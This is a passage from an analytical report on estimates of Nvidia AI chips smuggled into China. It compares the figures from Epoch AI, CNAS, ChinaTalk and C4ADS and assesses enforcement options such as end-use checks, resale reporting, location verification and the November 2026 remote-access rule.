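The detection rate has the biggest effect on the estimate. Epoch AI's range for it is 10% to 80%, though a note gives 10% to 60%. In the simplified calculation above, a rate of 10% produces 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a rate of 80% produces 190,000. These results span almost all of Epoch AI's interval for the diversion side. Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), arguing that investigators who catch a repeat offender also uncover the earlier shipments.

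A single detection rate also suits this list poorly, because two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the total. Applied to schemes of every size, a rate of 25% implies that for each one as large as Super Micro's, about three more remain hidden. Very large schemes may be much easier to notice than small ones, and if so, the estimate is too high.

One later report makes large undetected schemes more plausible. Grunewald cites two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. They say she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That many chips would be about half of Epoch AI's median estimate. But the allegation comes from two unnamed people, and Megaspeed may have bought some of the chips.

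Megaspeed is the other major uncertainty. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 chips is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. In the simplified calculation, leaving Megaspeed out lowers the total to about 435,000 H100-equivalents, and counting all 50,000 chips as smuggled raises it to about 790,000. If Nvidia did later find "substantially" all the chips, as it says, the number smuggled is far below 50,000. But Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

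Epoch AI's minimum of $1.25 billion for Super Micro is easier to defend, because it is half of what the Southeast Asian buyer purchased and prosecutors allege that "most" of the servers went to China. The servers' electricity needs support the allegation. Grunewald calculates that they would have required more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand, where the buyer is reportedly based, has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total.

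Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the smuggled chips with. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. Smuggling on that scale could be minor for Nvidia's sales and still very important for the export controls.

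### Earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in June 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In one, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies. In the other, a few cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order between 10,000 and 100,000 GPUs each and send on at least 40% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers were operating on a large scale, a 20% chance that both routes were in use, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

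For the small-seller estimate, Grunewald and Fist started from about 70 distributors that the *Wall Street Journal* had found, 25 of which its reporters could verify. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year each, or 118,000 chips a year in total. But the average seller in the news reports handled only about 200 a year, which would give a total of 15,000. The estimate is much higher because Grunewald and Fist allowed for a few very large sellers, and reporters had found single orders of 2,000 chips or more.

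They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies a total of nearly 100,000 if the other listings were similar. These listings are also public records, and they imply about 200 times as many chips as C4ADS counted. But sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers may offer the same stock. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

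Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, well inside the CNAS range. Its headline figure is much higher mainly because it also covers 2025, when Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more chips and about half of them were Blackwells. Epoch AI also had evidence from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which became public after the CNAS paper.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a figure between the two.

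| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. Their agreement therefore mainly reflects their similar assumptions.

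The medians can also change a lot after a single piece of news. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro charges. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later median for that year was eleven times as high.

ChinaTalk made one independent check. A colleague estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models need and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of all sources of supply. But smuggled chips make up only about 16% of that total. Without them, the supply estimate would be about 2.3 million, well within its margin of error, so the check doesn't test the smuggling figure.

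### The Financial Times and the trade statistics

The *Financial Times* instead looked at sales inside China. It found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into the country in the three months after the US government tightened the controls in April 2025. It relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* notes that the newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them.

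That is about 75 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments, in a twelfth of the time. Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips. A contract is much better evidence of a sale than an advertisement, and it can reveal private deals that never appear in a government notice. But the $1 billion can't be added to the other cases, because some of the same servers may well be counted in both. Super Micro servers were popular with the sellers that the *Financial Times* investigated, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them were diverted in the same spring.

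Government trade statistics offer another way to judge the scale. When Malaysia exports a server to China, both countries should record it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of eight-GPU servers at $299,000 each, it would represent about 86,000 GPUs.

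The gap fits a pattern in which smugglers deceive Malaysian customs but declare the servers openly in China, but it could also have innocent explanations. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. China could therefore count a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as a Malaysian import, even though Malaysia never recorded it as an export to China. The statistics also don't show whether the servers held restricted chips. Still, they cover trade that an analyst could not find by searching for "H100".

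### What public records favour

Public records are more likely to capture diversion when the route passes through a country that sells company-level trade data, the sender names the chip, or the buyer has to publish its purchases.

A recent seizure in Malaysia shows how much a shipment's description matters. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips, which the paperwork described as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars, reports that the servers were bound for another location in Asia. By comparison, the combined value of all 50 shipments C4ADS traced would buy only about 45 eight-GPU servers.

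In October Malaysia announced another interception, of servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the destination only as "another Asian country". Both cases are too recent for C4ADS's data, but a search for chip names would have missed them anyway. One of these shipments was worth nearly as much as everything C4ADS traced over three years.

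Private buyers are just as hard to see. Grunewald and Fist describe a company in eastern China that ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The company made electrical appliances, according to Epoch AI, so it had no general duty to publish a tender. The order was worth about 70 times as much as all the university purchases that C4ADS found combined.

This affects the picture of who buys the chips as well as the total. Epoch AI's cases suggest that most of the computing power goes through a few large operations, increasingly with Blackwell chips, whereas C4ADS's records alone might suggest that the typical buyer is a university ordering a handful of older GPUs. But Epoch AI's cases are also biased, because reporters and prosecutors are more likely to pursue a $100 million order than a single server. The small purchases in C4ADS's records are useful partly because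 other investigators would overlook them.

### What overlapping datasets could reveal

If two investigations search independently, the number of cases they both find can indicate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They might mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch 50. If 10 of the 50 have marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds around 500 fish.

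C4ADS could try this with the six shipments of A100s and H100s in All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025). If three of the six were also among C4ADS's 50, the estimated total would be 50 × 6 ÷ 3 = 100 shipments. The estimate would be 50 if all six were among them and 300 if only one was. An estimate from so few shipments would be very rough.

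A more serious problem is that the two groups probably searched in similar ways. Both used trade data, and neither could easily have spotted a GPU server labelled as tea or toys, disguises that Grunewald and Fist mention. If both groups find the same easy cases, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The estimate would cover only shipments whose records name the chip, not all diversion. Comparing the university purchases that C4ADS found with those that Reuters and WireScreen found would have the same weakness.

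Court cases would be a better test, since their evidence comes from messages, informants and seized goods, which don't depend on an honest customs description. C4ADS could check whether its trade data contain the 400 A100s in the Florida case, some of which allegedly went through Malaysia during the period it studied. If it did the same for 20 known shipments and found two, that would suggest its method detects around 10% of such shipments. Even a rough figure would be a better basis for an estimate than a comparison with tax evasion, though it would measure only what trade data capture.

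For Russia, researchers had an unusually independent sample because investigators could examine the chips in Russian military equipment that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Nobody is gathering hardware like that in China. A small substitute comes from Lava, an Israeli security firm that detected 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware, Lava can't tell where the chips physically are, so researchers can't yet match them with a shipment.

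### The $4.6 billion in the headlines

The purchases and shipments that C4ADS documented are worth about $15 million in total. Yet the headline of Ferreira's (2026) article on the report, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, is about sales to China worth billions. The only figure of that size in C4ADS's summary is the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia, and C4ADS doesn't claim that any particular part of it went on to China.

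The headline may still be true, but the support for it comes from Epoch AI's model, not from anything C4ADS documented. At $30,000 per chip, even the model's low estimate of 211,000 chips would be worth more than $6 billion.

Connor (2026), *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, is more careful, because its headline attaches the figure to the importer and not to chips in China. But the full headline describes the network as "funneling" restricted chips into China, so a hurried reader could easily take $4.6 billion as the value of the chips that arrived there. The headline also links Megaspeed to the network more firmly than C4ADS does.

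C4ADS is partly to blame for these readings, because its summary gives the $4.6 billion figure in the opening paragraph, just after stating that chips continue to reach China. Epoch AI handled the same company better by considering only the chips that Nvidia hadn't found, worth about $1.7 billion, and allowing for the possibility that none had gone to China.

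## What do public records miss, and what could fill the gaps?

Anyone checking the $15 million of purchases and shipments that C4ADS documented needs the underlying records. C4ADS offers most of the data behind its fact sheet's examples on request, so it decides who sees that data and in what form.

An outsider could try to repeat the search instead. The cost depends on the finding.

| Finding | Where the records are | Cost to an outsider | What C4ADS could publish to help |
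|---|---|---|---|
| 56 chips | Chinese procurement websites | Free, but the work requires Chinese and a lot of time | Project number, date and chip model for each contract |
| 50 shipments | Commercial trade databases | A subscription | Date, model, quantity and declared value for each shipment |
| Megaspeed's owners | Company registers in several countries | A small fee per extract, or a subscription to a company database | An ownership chart with the date of each extract |

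A project number would let readers find the original notice and any later notice that changed or cancelled the purchase. Customs declaration numbers would let other subscribers look up the same shipments. The numbers would also show whether C4ADS counted any delivery twice, and whether its 50 shipments include the six that All Eyes on Wagner found.

All Eyes on Wagner named the companies in its Vietnamese case, so anyone could check the link to China in the parent company's annual reports. Those reports also made it look more likely that the case was an ordinary transfer within one corporate group. Publishing such details can therefore strengthen one part of a finding and weaken another.

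C4ADS may have good reasons for withholding details. Data vendors often forbid customers from republishing their records, and a full list could expose a freight forwarder that did nothing wrong. But a table of 50 rows without company names would avoid most of these problems. It would show how many chips were shipped, whether each model was restricted when it shipped, and whether a few large deliveries made up most of the $13.4 million.

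C4ADS could also let an independent reviewer see the records in confidence. Even a small sample would help. If ten of the 50 shipments were wrongly classified, a random sample of ten would have only about an 8% chance of missing them all.

### Records that disappear

Chinese records can become harder to get after foreigners use them. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Wind, a data provider in Shanghai, had stopped giving some foreign clients company-registration data. The newspaper linked the wider restrictions to reports by American think tanks, including CSET, that relied on open Chinese sources. The academic database CNKI also cut off foreign universities from part of its collection in spring 2023.

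Buyers can also keep publishing notices but give fewer details. Chinese military notices often identify the buyer only as "a certain unit". Other notices, like the one from Jinan, are vague about the product. Such wording makes a purchase harder to find, though it doesn't prove that anyone was hiding it from foreign readers.

Trends are hard to measure with public records. Suppose C4ADS repeats its search in 2027 and finds 20 chips instead of 56. Universities may have bought fewer chips, or they may have stopped naming them in their notices. C4ADS could partly separate these explanations by counting how many server notices still give a GPU model.

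Saved copies are valuable because notices can disappear from the web. If C4ADS kept the documents from its 2024 search, it may now hold notices that no longer exist online. An archive is much more convincing if someone outside the organisation can confirm when each page was saved.

Publishing a buyer's name and the search method makes a finding easier to check, but other buyers can also learn from it what to leave out of future notices. Delaying publication until researchers have archived related notices would reduce the damage, but officials would get older information.

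### Chips that never cross the border

Even a complete set of trade records wouldn't show who uses a chip. A customs entry may name a Malaysian company as consignee, while that company's customer is in Beijing. The customer can send its code and data over the network, train a model on the servers in Malaysia, and download the result.

For years, US export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore generally rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy.

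TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed and others built businesses on this difference. Congress was already taking more interest in remote access in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The government reopened H200 sales to China that month.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals by requiring a licence to send chips that the sender knows will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications case by case. The requirement also covers data centres that serve companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

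The threshold equals about 330 B200s, which would fill 42 eight-GPU servers and draw roughly 0.6 megawatts before cooling. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) argues that this low threshold covers almost any AI data centre. These figures support her on size, since large AI sites use a hundred times as much electricity. But a data centre of any size stays below the threshold if it has no Chinese customers.

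Small rentals also stay below the threshold. The 16 H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented total about 250,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta would total about seven times the threshold if they were B200s. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that train large models and would do little about the kind of buyer in C4ADS's purchasing records.

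Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid, according to Morrison Foerster:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule also applies when an operator starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived, even if that operator had no part in the original sale.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove them from the rule.

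A customer that rents modest amounts from several unconnected operators could still stay under the limit at each one, and no operator would necessarily know about the customer's other rentals.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see, may be harder to police. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of the exemption's users. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also develop large AI models. The same GPU can run a recommender system in the daytime and train a model at night. Checking that a customer keeps to the exempt use would require the operator's logs, because the chip's location and owner stay the same when its use changes.

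### What happened to shipments

Expecting tighter rules, some Chinese companies were contacting operators abroad to reserve Nvidia capacity a week before the rule took effect, and smaller AI laboratories were considering it, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). These accounts come from three unnamed people and describe plans, so they are better evidence that companies were worried than of how much capacity they secured.

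Signing early wouldn't have protected a contract for long. A data centre that was already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions".

The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer has a US parent. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatens measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

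The effect in Southeast Asia was immediate. Dell and Super Micro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. It was unclear how long the stoppage would last. As the deadline approached, an executive at a cloud provider complained that "no one knows how to apply for this license."

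Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, was among the companies hurt by the rule. Two sources told the newspaper that some of its bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit. The rule was meant to restrict this kind of arrangement, so Aolani's trouble is a sign that the rule is working as intended. It is harder to justify making a Malaysian or Thai buyer with no Chinese customers wait for a licence because of where it is.

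The stoppage isn't evidence of how many earlier shipments were diverted. TechSpot reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. A control on a trade this large will stop many lawful orders even if only a small share of the chips was being diverted.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be reluctant to enforce the rule. According to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented, and inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Whether or not he is right, the department will have to process the licences.

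From 19 November 2026, the rule generally requires a licence to ship an H100 to Malaysia for a company without a US parent. A shipment record can then show that the first leg of a route needed a licence, rather than looking like an ordinary unlicensed sale. But outsiders still can't see who has a licence. The new applications, customer checks and exporters' reports will mostly fill gaps in BIS's files, and they will help C4ADS only if the government releases some of them.

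### What inspections can add

An end-use check could fill the gap between a customs entry and the place where a chip is running.

BIS has few people to carry out checks. It completed well over 1,000 worldwide in fiscal 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer was responsible for both Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed's imports alone would fill about 17,000 eight-GPU servers, and that officer also had other companies and goods to check.

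Inspectors don't have to examine every server. If a tenth of the machines at a site are replicas, an inspector who picks 30 at random, switches them on and reads their serial numbers electronically has a 96% chance of finding at least one replica. That chance is almost the same for a site with 1,000 servers as for one with 17,000. But if only 1% are replicas, the same check will find none about three times in four.

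The main objection to on-site checks is that they show only where the servers are on the day of the visit. A company could move them the following week, so BIS agents' June 2025 visit to Megaspeed can't establish where its chips are now. Repeated unannounced visits would help, but foreign governments decide what US officials may do on their territory. In China, BIS needs the Commerce Ministry's agreement for each check, so a university there that has bought restricted chips is very unlikely to get a surprise visit.

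### Serial numbers and resale reports

Manufacturers' records could link a machine in China to its first buyer. The public warranty database that Bloomberg used for the Shanghai rack led only to the manufacturer. If server makers kept a searchable list of serial numbers and buyers and shared it with BIS, an investigator who found one of those numbers in a Chinese document could ask about it the same day.

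Such a list wouldn't reveal much unless someone first found a number inside China. Purchase notices rarely include these numbers, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason to use independent repair firms in Shenzhen instead of making warranty claims. Server makers would also object to giving outsiders their customer lists. A public tool could avoid that objection by confirming only the manufacturer and the country of first delivery, but smugglers could also use it to check what others could learn from a number.

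Mandatory resale reports would help trace chips past the first buyer. Each owner who resold a restricted chip would have to give BIS the chip's serial number and the new owner's name. The usual argument against such a scheme is that honest resellers would do the paperwork while dishonest ones lied.

The argument is only partly convincing, because a missing or false report would be useful evidence. Prosecutors now have to show where a server went and what the seller knew. With a reporting duty, they could start with the simpler fact that the company no longer has the server and never reported selling it. The scheme would still need people to read the reports and inspect the owners, and it would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already brought into China.

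### Can a chip report where it is?

Location verification would replace occasional visits with a regular electronic check. The most common proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The computer checks the signature and measures the delay.

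Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive any sooner than that.

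This makes the test good at confirming that a chip is nearby but much worse at proving that it has left. A slow reply may come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one on a busy network in Johor. A missing reply may mean that someone smuggled the chip, switched it off or put it in storage. The method also fails if someone copies the secret key to another machine, so it depends on how well the hardware protects that key.

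The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export and would require exporters to report credible signs of diversion. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were pushing in November 2026 to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. A location requirement could become law that way without passing as a separate bill.

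Nvidia has built something similar but opposes making it mandatory. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from network delays. Smugglers won't install it, but it could help an honest company show a supplier or an inspector that its chips are where they should be. If most operators used it, those that refused would attract more attention.

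In August 2025, when some politicians and commentators were calling for chips that the US government could track or disable, Nvidia objected that a built-in "kill switch" or secret access would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. The company denied that there were any.

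The security argument against a kill switch is strong, because an attacker with one stolen credential could shut down chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. The argument against location checks is weaker, because a chip can answer a timed message without giving anyone the power to turn it off, as Nvidia's optional software suggests. But any compulsory feature adds code that attackers can probe, and foreign customers may not believe that it does only what the US government says.

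Lawful buyers would face burdens too. Some keep their servers off the internet for security and would need an exemption or a special device on site. Others would have to explain false alarms. If 1% of 136,000 chips failed to respond in time because of ordinary faults, officials would have 1,360 cases to investigate, more than twice the number of chips C4ADS probably found in total.

### Informants, electricity and satellite images

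A whistleblower can reveal what people intended, which no kind of trade record shows. A tip and a worker's account both helped investigators in the Houston case. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. For a penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252 million, that would be $25 million to $76 million.

Rewards of this size would probably bring in more tips from employees of large suppliers in places like Singapore and Taiwan. They would also attract tips based on grudges or guesses, and BIS would have to separate those from the good ones with its current staff. An informant inside China would take a much greater personal risk, and the US government could offer little protection there.

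Electricity records and satellite images can help check very large sites, so they would be most useful for a company as large as Megaspeed. A satellite image can show cooling equipment and a new substation, and a power contract puts an upper limit on how many servers could be running.

Neither overhead imagery nor electricity data can identify a chip. From above, a building full of Huawei processors looks much like one full of Nvidia's, and it draws power in the same way. Both sources also miss small purchases. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would use about 70 kilowatts, too little to notice in a university campus's normal power use.

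### What would C4ADS's recommendations change?

C4ADS recommends sustained coordination between BIS and its regional partners, "meaningful" verification of end users after a sale, and private-sector compliance that continues after the goods have shipped. In its fact sheet, it also recommends stronger rules for checking intermediaries and says chip producers should verify who receives their products. These recommendations address some of the three findings better than others.

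| Recommendation | University purchases | Shipments through Asia | Megaspeed's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with regional partners | Little effect, since the sales happen inside China | Strong, if transit countries inspect goods before they leave | Useful, because Singapore's police can see the closed register of controllers |
| Verification after sale | Very difficult in China | Could reveal that a buyer no longer has its servers | Would locate the hardware but not identify the owners |
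| Continuing private compliance | Could affect authorised suppliers, but hardly any small resellers | Could stop repeat sales to a suspicious buyer | Could detect a change of ownership after the first sale |

The case for coordination is the clearest. Malaysian officers intercepted two shipments of AI servers in 2026 and could open the boxes, which no American researcher could do. But a transit country pays for the inspections and may lose business, while the security benefit goes mainly to the United States. The threat of penalties in the November rule may persuade some governments to help, though it could also make them less willing to share what they find.

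C4ADS found its most specific evidence in the university purchases, which its recommendations would do the least to stop. By the time a reseller in China signs a contract with a university, the chip is usually beyond the reach of BIS and Nvidia's sales staff. Preventing these sales means intercepting the chips earlier, on a route that the purchase notice doesn't identify. To identify that route, C4ADS would have to find the serial numbers or persuade BIS to ask the manufacturers about the suppliers.

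The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires some continuing compliance through the customer checks in its November rule. Large companies can afford lawyers and databases for these checks, but a small distributor may stop selling to anyone with a complicated ownership chain, including companies that have done nothing wrong.

The fact sheet also lists three weaknesses in the controls themselves: unresolved screening requirements for overseas chip factories, resale through third parties outside China, and the lack of a permanent legal framework. The November rule tightens the requirements for factories and adds licence requirements for five likely resale countries. It doesn't supply a permanent framework, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027, and can amend or withdraw it without a vote in Congress.
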